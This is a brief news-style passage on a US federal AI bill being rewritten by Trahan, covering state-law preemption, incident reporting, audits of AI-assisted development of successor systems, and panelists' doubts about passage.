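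Trahan has been rewriting the bill since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI helps build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one.
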